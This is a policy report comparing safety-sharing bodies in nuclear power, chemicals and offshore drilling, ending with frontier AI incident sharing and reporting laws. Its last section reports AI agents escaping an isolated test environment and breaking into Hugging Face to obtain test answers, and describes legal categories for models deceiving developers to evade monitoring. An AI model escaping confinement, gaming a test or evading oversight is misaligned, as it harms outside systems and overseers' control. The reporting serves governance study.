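A German database keeps its contributors anonymous while sharing their lessons with the public. Mitropetros and Gasche's *History Does Not Have to Repeat Itself* describes how it protects the companies that submit incidents, and Forrester notes that anyone can read its analyses for free. American companies have had to report serious accidental releases to the federal Chemical Safety Board since March 2020. The board began publishing summaries in January 2025 with a first volume of 26 events, according to ISHN's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board to Provide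 the Public with More Information* (2025). Painting & Coating Industry found that the board received 133 reports in 2025, about as many as the Center's database gained in three or four years.

### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox published the best-known test of Responsible Care in 2000. Since 1987, American factories have had to report emissions of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, until 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

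Simply adding up pounds of emissions would have treated methanol as if it were as dangerous as chlorine gas. King and Lenox therefore weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a plant's emissions in a given year were

E = Σ w_c · e_c

where e_c is the number of pounds of chemical c that the plant released and w_c is the chemical's weight. The weights came from federal rules on accidental spills, which require emergency action after a spill of one pound of the most toxic chemicals but 5,000 pounds of the mildest. A pound of arsenic therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business. A plant that emitted more than predicted was dirty for its type.

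Companies were more likely to be members of Responsible Care if they were large, well known or focused on chemicals. Membership was also more likely among companies whose plants polluted more than similar plants, or that worked in more polluting parts of the industry.

Members then reduced their emissions more slowly than other companies. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Neither analysis showed members reducing emissions faster than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old pace.

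King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. In what economists call "adverse selection", a scheme attracts the least desirable participants because outsiders cannot tell them from the rest. A dirty company could use Responsible Care as a "smoke screen", since membership made it look like its cleaner competitors. After joining, it had less reason to improve because nobody checked whether it did.

The second half of this explanation is more convincing than the first. Most of the dirty companies had not joined to hide behind the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's figures in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution* show that 89 percent of their observations of participating plants came from companies that already belonged to the trade association in 1988 and 1989 and needed only to stay. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join after 1990 or that clean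 ones were leaving. Members may even have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from the effect of what kind of company chose to join. They used instruments, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. Conditions at a company's other plants can serve this purpose. For example, if officials in New Jersey pressed Dow to clean up a plant there, Dow would have more reason to join Responsible Care, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member. The pressure in New Jersey would not itself change the Louisiana plant's emissions. The method fails if a technique developed in New Jersey spreads to Louisiana.

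Another instrument was whether a company had belonged to the association before the programme existed. This one is more doubtful, because companies that joined a lobbying group early may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their pollution.

An early version of the study found no reduction in pollution per employee, and a few of its tests showed increases of 7 to 9 percent. In the final estimate, based on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to about four years of normal progress. One possible reason is that regulators watched participants less closely. The size of the increase is uncertain because of the doubts about the instruments, but two studies with different methods found no sign that the programme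 reduced pollution.

### Fewer accidents, perhaps

Responsible Care looks better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years. It counts accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, which employers had to report to the federal workplace safety agency.

Member plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year and other plants had 1.12, according to slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*. But member plants in the pollution study averaged 264 employees, compared with 102 at other plants, so members probably had fewer accidents per worker.

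The instrument this time was the share of a company's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law forced companies to cut these pollutants anyway, so Responsible Care's pollution code cost companies with a high share little extra, and they were more likely to join. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the required equipment, which burns or absorbs chemicals before air leaves the plant, does not affect accidents inside the plant.

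With this method, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. For accidents that involved leaks, fires, explosions, high pressure, or breaches of safety rules covered by the codes, the estimate was 5.75 per 100 plants, or 85.9 percent.

These two estimates cannot both be right. The second group of accidents is part of the first, so it can fall by more only if the other accidents in the first group increase. Those would have had to increase by 2.76 per 100 plants, but member plants had only about 0.4 per 100. The first estimate also implies that members would have had nearly four times as many accidents per plant as non-members if they had stayed out of the programme. The underlying result was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard.

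Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched member plants with similar plants outside the programme, and estimated that membership reduced accidents by 0.66 per 100 plants a year. Members actually had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, so the estimate implies a fall of about 30 percent from the 2.25 expected without the programme. This is easier to believe, though matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences between plants.

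If the programme did reduce accidents but not pollution, this may be because companies had more to gain from safety. An accident damages the company's own plant, and a good safety record can lower its insurance and legal costs. Managers can often prevent accidents by paying closer attention, and workers have an obvious interest in helping. Responsible Care encouraged that attention by making chief executives sign the annual reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution, however, usually requires expensive new equipment. Several of the chemicals in the federal emissions reports were also not otherwise regulated, so a company might gain nothing from releasing less.

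### Certification by outsiders

Terry Yosie, vice president of Responsible Care, told Duke's student newspaper, the Chronicle, that the programme's managers were taking the research by King and Duke's Lenox seriously and that the programme had been "significantly changed" during 2002 (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). A modern management system had replaced the old codes, and a mandatory security programme required third-party verification. Yosie had a fair point, since King and Lenox's data ended in 1996 and did not cover these changes.

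In June 2002 the association also approved independent certification for the whole programme. Every member had to obtain it between 2005 and the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. Companies could certify to Responsible Care's own management system or to a version combined with ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. These rules were still in force in 2013, and by then the association had added codes on process safety and product safety.

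Certification does not seem to have made much difference. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 plants inside and outside the programme before and after 2005 and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on the emissions of 821 plants.

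The accident result does not rule out a modest benefit from certification. In the larger sample that Li and colleagues used in 2014, member plants had only about 55 serious accidents in sixteen years, so the study might not have detected an effect even if certification had prevented a quarter of the accidents that would otherwise have happened after 2005. Li and colleagues suggest that plants already had good reasons to be safe. They also found no significant safety advantage from membership between 1995 and 2010, so any early benefit may have faded, or other companies may have caught up. Certifiers may also have been checking the wrong thing, because a company can have well-documented procedures and still have accidents.

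The American Chemistry Council reports that its members' distribution incidents fell by about 26 percent between 2017 and 2024, while the volume they shipped rose by 9 percent. Without figures for non-members, it is hard to tell how much Responsible Care contributed to this improvement.

### How Responsible Care differs from INPO

| | INPO | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 22 members in 2025, including every company licensed to run or build a commercial US reactor | 191 members in 2000, making many different chemicals, with most small firms outside |
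| What outsiders can see | The NRC publishes reports of events at each plant | Federal databases list each plant's toxic emissions and serious accidents |
| Inspection | Teams that include other operators' staff visit about every two years | Companies assessed themselves at first; outsiders have certified their management practices since 2005 |
| Penalties | Pressure from chief executives, the insurer and the NRC | Expulsion in theory, but the association had never used it by 2014 |
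| Trade secrets | Few, since every plant sells the same electricity | The process itself may be a company's main advantage |

The differences in number and variety affect both learning and peer pressure. A stuck relief valve at one pressurised-water reactor is a warning to every other plant of that type, but a paint manufacturer may learn very little from an accident at a chlorine plant. A chief executive is also more likely to feel embarrassed among two dozen people who run the same kind of plant than on a list of 191 companies.

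Chemical companies' failures are public but hard to interpret. To find out which companies polluted more than similar companies, King and Lenox had to weight hundreds of chemicals and write a computer program to match emissions reports with a business directory. Few neighbours or journalists would do that, whereas anyone can see that a reactor has been shut for months. A member of Responsible Care could therefore do badly for years without the public noticing. The share prices that Barnett and King studied suggest that the programme could still protect the industry's reputation.

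King and Lenox attribute INPO's success partly to the NRC. They suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", because a trade association isn't legally free to punish its own members and has little desire to.

Chemical distributors, the firms that deliver manufacturers' products, show that a trade association can sometimes enforce its own rules. Responsible Care required manufacturers to audit their distributors, who grew tired of a different audit from every supplier. Their association created a single code and made outside verification compulsory. Nash reports that the association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to take part in a review, and nine more after 1998 for refusing on-site inspections. It could be strict because distributors needed to satisfy the manufacturers, who could take their business elsewhere. But none of the twelve was expelled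 for failing a check, and Nash had no evidence on whether distributors became safer.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. A company can often describe a failed pump without revealing what was flowing through it, but a useful account of a runaway reaction may have to include the ingredients, the temperature and the order in which workers added things. A competitor can learn from these details without knowing whose plant it was, so anonymity protects a company's reputation but not its chemical process. King and Lenox think a very large company might share valuable technology with weaker ones if their accidents hurt it enough. Exxon did give the Center its software, but that software recorded accidents and revealed nothing about how Exxon made its chemicals. Nobody has measured how many incidents companies withhold to protect their processes, and the database's founding rules mention lawsuits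 more explicitly than trade secrets.

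## Attempts to extend the model to offshore drilling and new reactor companies

After an oil well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, a presidential commission urged the oil industry to set up a body like INPO, but the industry ended up with something weaker. INPO is now trying to recruit start-ups that are building new kinds of reactor, though most had not joined by April 2026. In both groups one firm's accident can badly hurt the rest, so something besides this shared risk must have helped the utilities create INPO in 1979.

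### A near miss on another Transocean rig

The Deepwater Horizon belonged to Transocean, the world's largest operator of offshore rigs, and was drilling the Macondo well for BP. Crews fill a well with drilling mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas below. Before the rig leaves, they seal the well with cement and replace mud with lighter seawater. If the cement leaks, oil and gas can then rise to the rig.

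To check the seal, the crew lowers the pressure in the well and watches whether it rises again. At Macondo it rose, which meant the well had failed the test, but the people in charge took the result as a pass, according to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012). The blowout on 20 April killed 11 men.

Four months earlier, on 23 December 2009, another Transocean rig, the Sedco 711, had nearly suffered the same disaster on a Shell oil field in the North Sea. OE Digital's *Macondo and the Presidential Commission* recounts that gas entered the pipe between the well and the rig while the crew was replacing the fluid in the well with seawater. Dark liquid sprayed across the deck, and workers ran for the lifeboats.

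The presidential commission found that nobody had passed on the lessons of such near misses to the Deepwater Horizon's crew (Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). Fox News' *Safety warning preceded gulf rig blast* (2015) reports instead that Transocean issued a ten-page advisory on 5 April and that the crew was among those warned. Perhaps the company sent the advisory but the crew never absorbed it. Even if the advisory arrived, Transocean took 103 days to warn its own rigs, and the blowout followed 15 days later. INPO and its members took 52 days to warn the whole industry after the power failure at Byron.

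BP and Halliburton needed the warning as well as Transocean's crew, because BP had designed the well and the procedure for leaving it, and Halliburton had supplied the cement. Halliburton had also cemented a well off Australia that blew out in August 2009 after its cement seal failed. The Australian inquiry thought it inappropriate to criticise Halliburton, because the company operating the well had controlled the work. Transocean and Halliburton, both BP contractors, therefore had recent experience of how a well like Macondo could fail, but neither was responsible for the whole well.

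### Why the commission wanted an INPO for oil

The industry had plenty of accidents to learn from. The Oil Spill Commission listed 79 losses of well control in the American part of the Gulf between 1996 and 2009. Offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission concluded that the danger of the work itself could not explain the difference.

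The commission thought the oil industry had the same motive as the utilities after Three Mile Island, since one company's blowout could threaten everyone's business, and that the industry could afford to pay for inspections. It doubted that government inspectors would ever match the industry's expertise, partly because the government paid so much less. INPO avoids this problem by paying industry salaries and borrowing staff. The federal government owns the oil beneath the outer continental shelf, so it could make membership of a safety institute a condition of drilling there.

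The commission also saw reasons not to copy INPO exactly. American nuclear power in 2010 consisted of 26 utilities running a few types of reactor at 66 fixed sites. Oil rigs move, the geology and technology keep changing, and the companies range from large multinationals to small independents. Oil executives would want assurances that working together on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. Michael Bromwich, then head of the federal offshore regulator, warned that companies might be reluctant to let inspections reveal proprietary techniques to competitors.

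The number of firms is probably the least serious of these obstacles. The commission noted that there were about as many exploratory rigs on the outer continental shelf as nuclear sites, so an institute could have started with those. It also cited Rees's finding that each nuclear utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island. INPO's members became a close community partly by working together there.

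The effect of secrecy is harder to assess. Rex Tillerson, then chief executive of ExxonMobil, told the commission that "safety is not proprietary". But petroleum engineers cited by the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council said that drilling companies were generally unwilling to publish all their errors, because of competition, legal liability and complications with business partners. These are objections to publication, so a confidential system like INPO's might have met them. However, members of the drilling contractors' association doubted that companies would share near misses even with one another while they could still be held liable.

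The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, already wrote technical standards that the government often adopted as regulations. But the commission insisted that the new body be separate from API, because API was also the industry's main lobbyist. API had resisted a rule requiring every offshore company to adopt a full safety management system, and had opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped to identify risks. It also worked by consensus, and one industry representative told the commission that its safety standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. Regulations based on such standards were weak too.

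A lobbyist also has a conflict of interest over hazard information. Good records of near misses are the best evidence for stricter rules, and API's members were paying it to argue against those rules.

### What the Center for Offshore Safety became

API created the Center for Offshore Safety soon after the disaster and kept it within its own organisation, which saved the cost of setting up a new administration. According to the National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023), the Center belongs to API's technical side, which is organised separately from its lobbying. Members discuss safety data and publish an annual summary. Companies must now have outside auditors check their safety management systems, and the Center accredits those auditors. It had approved five auditing firms by 2022 (World Oil, 2022).

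Membership is voluntary. The Center's members account for about 60 percent of production on the outer continental shelf and about 75 percent of the industry by hours worked. In 2016 the National Academies again called for an independent safety organisation with no lobbying role, and suggested separating the Center from API (*Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*). The proposal would have required every company working offshore to join (WorkBoat, *Report offshore safety culture reform must go further*). The Center's director replied that the Center had already carried out several of the report's recommendations and gave non-members access to its work. "We'd love for everybody to be a member," he told Oil & Gas Journal (*Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, 2016). By 2023 the Center was still part of API and companies could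 still drill without joining, though lower fees had attracted some smaller firms.

The federal safety regulator pays for a separate reporting system, SafeOCS, which pools incident data and publishes anonymous totals. By July 2022, the companies that contributed voluntarily accounted for 92 percent of offshore production but were only a small share of offshore companies. The companies that don't contribute matter because the 79 accidents on the commission's list involved dozens of smaller firms as well as Shell, Chevron and BP.

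Individual workers rarely report to SafeOCS. The aviation system it is modelled on receives about 100,000 reports a year, and the law gives people who report their own mistakes to it some protection from punishment, provided they have not committed a crime. SafeOCS can conceal a worker's name but offers no such protection.

The National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023) finds that offshore safety management has improved overall since 2010, but that companies' commitment to it varies widely. It found no industry-wide effort to strengthen safety culture. The Center's indicators were mixed, and the available data were still not good enough to estimate the risk of another catastrophe. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog, similarly says the Center has strengthened companies' management systems but fallen short in gathering data. It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the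 Center, because the government also created a dedicated safety regulator and wrote new rules for controlling wells.

### Reactor start-ups outside INPO

The US Department of Energy runs a pilot programme in which companies can test new reactors under its authorisation. According to Nuclear News' *ANS Winter Conference* (2025), the aim was to get at least three reactors running by 4 July 2026 and to help the companies attract private funding by testing their designs sooner. In April 2026 Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in the pilot, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

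Of the other eight companies, Oklo hoped to join that year, and Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy thought they might join at some point. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying what they planned, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to the reactor company Aalo, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. He said Aalo would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, thought newcomers would question any expense that did not add directly to their profits. He said they have not seen INPO make a plant more reliable and are more likely to regard it as red tape.

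INPO argues that an accident at any reactor would hurt every reactor company, and that cooperation also saves money by preventing shutdowns. It has invited newcomers to join an advisory committee and say what support they need. In *Member Services*, it advertises services adaptable to "any operating model, scale, or technology". Jeff Place told Gallier that INPO already had experience with an unconventional reactor, the gas-cooled plant at Shidao Bay in China. He also pointed out that even when a reactor design is new, much of the equipment that turns its heat into electricity is familiar.

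When Gallier asked whether competition between developers and their investors was an obstacle, Place said that developers understandably wanted to protect their intellectual property. By April, INPO had signed non-disclosure agreements with seven companies outside its supplier programme so that they could at least talk. A start-up that depends on investors has reason to keep its design secret and to spend its time and money on getting a reactor running, though Place did not say that investors had told anyone to stay out.

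Aalo's test reactor started a chain reaction over the Independence Day weekend, about three months after the company said it was too early to commit to INPO. It was the fourth advanced American design to do so (NRIC's *Industry Accomplishment*). Five new designs reached this stage between June and November, according to POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026). Aalo's test was at zero power, which produces almost no heat, so there was little risk of the kind of accident that wrecked TMI-2. A start-up at this stage can reasonably say that it has little operating experience to share, but it could still learn from other plants' experience before its reactor runs at full power.

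INPO has since recruited one advanced reactor company, TerraPower, which was not among the nine. TerraPower joined on 21 July, becoming the first such company to be an operating member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). It was already in the supplier programme. The NRC had approved its permit to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming in March, and construction began in April.

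### Fewer hours of inspection by the NRC

While INPO looks for new members, the regulator that backs it, the NRC, is cutting inspections of existing plants. In February 2026 its executive director for operations, Michael King, proposed cutting direct inspection by 38 percent at a typical site with two reactors (*Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026)). The commissioners approved the change in March, reducing the annual total at such a site from 2,018 hours to 1,245 (Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026)). Resources for security inspections will fall by about half, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

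King argued that plants had improved much faster than the NRC had reduced its inspections. Annual accident precursors had fallen by about 60 percent since 2000, and scrams had roughly halved, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024. These declines are better grounds for cutting inspections than a fall in the number of faults inspectors find, because having fewer inspectors can reduce the number of faults found but doesn't prevent scrams.

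Some of the individual cuts are harder to defend. King recommended fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the process that ate through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse without causing a scram. He also proposed abolishing the separate procedure for inspecting flood defences and moving its contents into two others, partly because the procedures overlapped. In general, the procedures he wanted to eliminate had not found many problems. That is weak evidence that an inspection is unnecessary when the hazard is rare, because inspections may find nothing for years before one prevents a disaster. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed.

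The NRC will still keep at least two resident inspectors at each plant and can still close a plant, so INPO's members still have their main reason to comply. But the NRC's chairman has justified fewer inspections partly by citing the industry's safety culture, and INPO's influence over that culture depends partly on the NRC. If both organizations became less demanding at the same time, neither would be well placed to notice.

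These cuts apply only to large conventional reactors. King's paper leaves open how the NRC will oversee the new designs, including whether they will need resident inspectors. Aalo said this uncertainty was why it had not committed to INPO, so the NRC's delay is also slowing INPO's recruitment.

### What the utilities of 1979 already had

The offshore oil industry did not create an equivalent of INPO, even though it had just been through a disaster, it could afford an institute, and a presidential commission had told it to create one. The new reactor companies have had no disaster of their own, but they would have a great deal to lose from another company's. Both groups lacked several features of INPO's original membership that had seemed unremarkable.

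INPO's model relied partly on a single company being responsible for each plant and employing the people who ran it. INPO therefore knew whom to ask about an event and which chief executive to embarrass. In offshore drilling, contractors do at least 80 percent of the work, but the regulator can require safety management systems only from the companies that hire them. Responsibility was never quite so simple in the nuclear industry either, as Babcock & Wilcox's unsent warning showed, and INPO still has less influence over suppliers than over utilities. Most of the new reactor companies are currently suppliers, although many hope to own plants.

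The utilities also had few technical secrets to protect, because they had bought their reactors from manufacturers. A report about a problem with a valve might embarrass Babcock & Wilcox, but it would not reveal anything the utility sold. A start-up that designs its own reactor would be revealing details of its main asset. Drilling contractors similarly compete on their equipment and methods.

Every utility with a reactor needed a licence from the same regulator and, later, insurance from a mutual that required INPO membership, so nobody had to persuade companies one at a time to stay. The government could have created a similar requirement offshore through its drilling leases, but it did not. The start-ups in the pilot can run test reactors with the Department of Energy's authorisation, and Place admitted in January that INPO had not decided its role in the pilot.

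The utilities had working plants, which gave them events to report and revenue to pay INPO's dues. Many reactor start-ups have only designs and must pay for everything with investors' money until they sell power.

TerraPower's case suggests that whether a reactor company joins depends more on its licence and plant than on whether it has secrets to protect. TerraPower has an unusual design to protect, but it joined within five months of the NRC approving its construction permit. One company is not much evidence, and joining does not show how much TerraPower will share. It plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028, so the reactor will not have any events to report for years.

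## What frontier AI developers share with one another today

Frontier AI developers already have plenty of hazard information to share with one another. Several of them build AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. In 2026 some of these agents broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems. Developers can pass on warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, but they don't have to, and outsiders can see very little of what they share there.

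### The March 2025 agreement

The forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI safety. Its members' experts and lawyers later spent about a year working out what firms could share and what legal protection they needed. All the members then signed an agreement, which the forum announced in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary and open only to members. It covers three categories of information:

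- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security. The forum's examples include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might tell the others who is attacking and how.
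- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list doesn't include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The forum wants to extend information sharing to other frontier developers and is considering how to include governments.

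Forum members may use the information they receive only for nine listed purposes, all concerned with safety or security, such as testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. This rule bars a firm's rivals from using its description of a dangerous new capability to build a better product. The forum does not explain how it would catch a member that broke the rule.

### What the forum reports about its first year

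The forum passed on some warnings before the agreement. It helped notify researchers at other member firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. By May the forum credited the sharing with concrete improvements across member firms.

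This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists only three publications: the announcement, the February update and the May brief. None gives the number of reports, describes a case or names an improvement that a firm made. The page does not list the agreement itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an index that assesses AI companies, called the details of how the agreement works and is used by firms "unclear". The forum's two later publications did little to clarify them.

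Some of this secrecy makes sense, because a published jailbreak would help attackers. But INPO and WANO keep their reports just as private and have still published some totals. The forum could publish similar figures without telling attackers anything useful.

### Where the forum stops short of INPO

| Step | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Defining an event | Engineers sort reports using written tests of significance | Defines categories of information, with no published list of events to report |
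| Duty to report | Members must enter the most urgent events within six working days | None, since sharing is voluntary |
| Independent analysis | INPO's engineers investigate and question the plant | None described |
| Recommendations | Members must comply with those in the top two levels of report | Some guidance, with no published duty to follow it |
| Checking | Inspection teams judge whether the response worked | None described |

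The forum therefore exchanges information and has begun to develop recommendations. Its unpublished agreement could include the other steps, but if it did, the forum would have had good reason to mention them.

The missing analysis may not matter much for jailbreaks, because a developer that receives one can test it on its own model the same day. An agent's escape from a test is harder to learn from. Another developer would need to know how the test was set up, what the agent was trying to do and why nobody stopped it, and finding that out requires an investigation.

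The forum's May brief distinguishes information sharing, which it describes as continuous and based on trust, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority about a specific event. The forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to its slides for NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The brief argues that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report, that very broad reporting rules would hide serious cases among minor ones, and that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses.

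INPO makes a similar case for candour, and the worry about too many reports is reasonable because the nuclear industry had that problem. But INPO could build on reports that federal rules already required, and it added reporting duties of its own. If neither the law nor the forum requires companies to report near misses, other developers will hear of one only when the company that had it decides to tell them, a choice Babcock & Wilcox also had after the valve stuck at Davis-Besse.

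### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) outline the event in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one unreleased. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards and confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers, apparently without anyone telling them to.

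*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers soon found similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had discovered or disclosed. In August OpenAI joined more than 130 companies in calling for a coordinated response to security threats from AI. Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* notes that the appeal followed breaches by unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

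These discoveries are a good argument for sharing, because once one company had described its accident, others knew what to look for. If any of the other incidents came before OpenAI's, a report on it might have led OpenAI to secure its test better. But the warning known to have worked was a public announcement. Nobody has said publicly whether the forum's members received anything more detailed.

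Other developers needed more detail than the first announcements gave. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed what was still unknown, including how hard it had been to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how OpenAI noticed the breach and how long that took. They also asked whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a long timeline, which Harmonious Discourse's blog post *The Courtesy Regime* praises as an attempt to help others learn.

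In September *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, found that voluntary investigations into the breach had produced concrete lessons about building safer systems, but that their narrow scope had left important questions unanswered. No law required a more thorough investigation. Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

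GovAI recommends that the law cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and use inside the company. It wants independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Developers would also have to plan a fix for each failure, someone would check that they had made it, and the whole industry would receive the lessons. These measures would supply most of the steps the forum lacks, but through governments instead of an industry body.

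### What companies must tell governments

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and all three define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that the definition misses so much because three of its four categories apply only if someone has suffered harm.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena think the breach of Hugging Face arguably met the first two of these three conditions, but that the third would have been the hardest to meet. A company therefore has to judge how dangerous an event was before it knows whether it must report the event, although one purpose of reporting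 is to let others help make that judgment. Even a required report needs to contain little more than a date and a short summary.

According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in November Californian politicians proposed going further, with emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the developers.

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of federal officials, adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is designing a system through which developers would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but they did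 not discuss any new rules at their first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes these practices. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions to do so, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "control near miss" is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

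*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported that there was still no consensus in July 2025 on what counted as an AI incident, a gap these definitions fill. The practices also ask developers to preserve evidence, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. The reports go to the three agencies, so other developers will benefit only if the agencies pass the lessons on, as INPO does.

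In mid-November, after its earlier warnings, the task force urged federal agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, initially for 12 months, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This responds to the fear, which Hoefer also raises, that a candid report will be used as evidence against the company that wrote it.

### What came of the September talks

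On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow development of the most advanced systems. Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He did not think the companies needed an antitrust exemption to do so, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment, but The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* had already reported that all three were in talks before the essay appeared.

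The main product so far is a plan for a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the accreditation of independent auditors.

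The companies modelled the body on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and it answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The new body would start without government oversight, and the reports do not describe any enforcement powers. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

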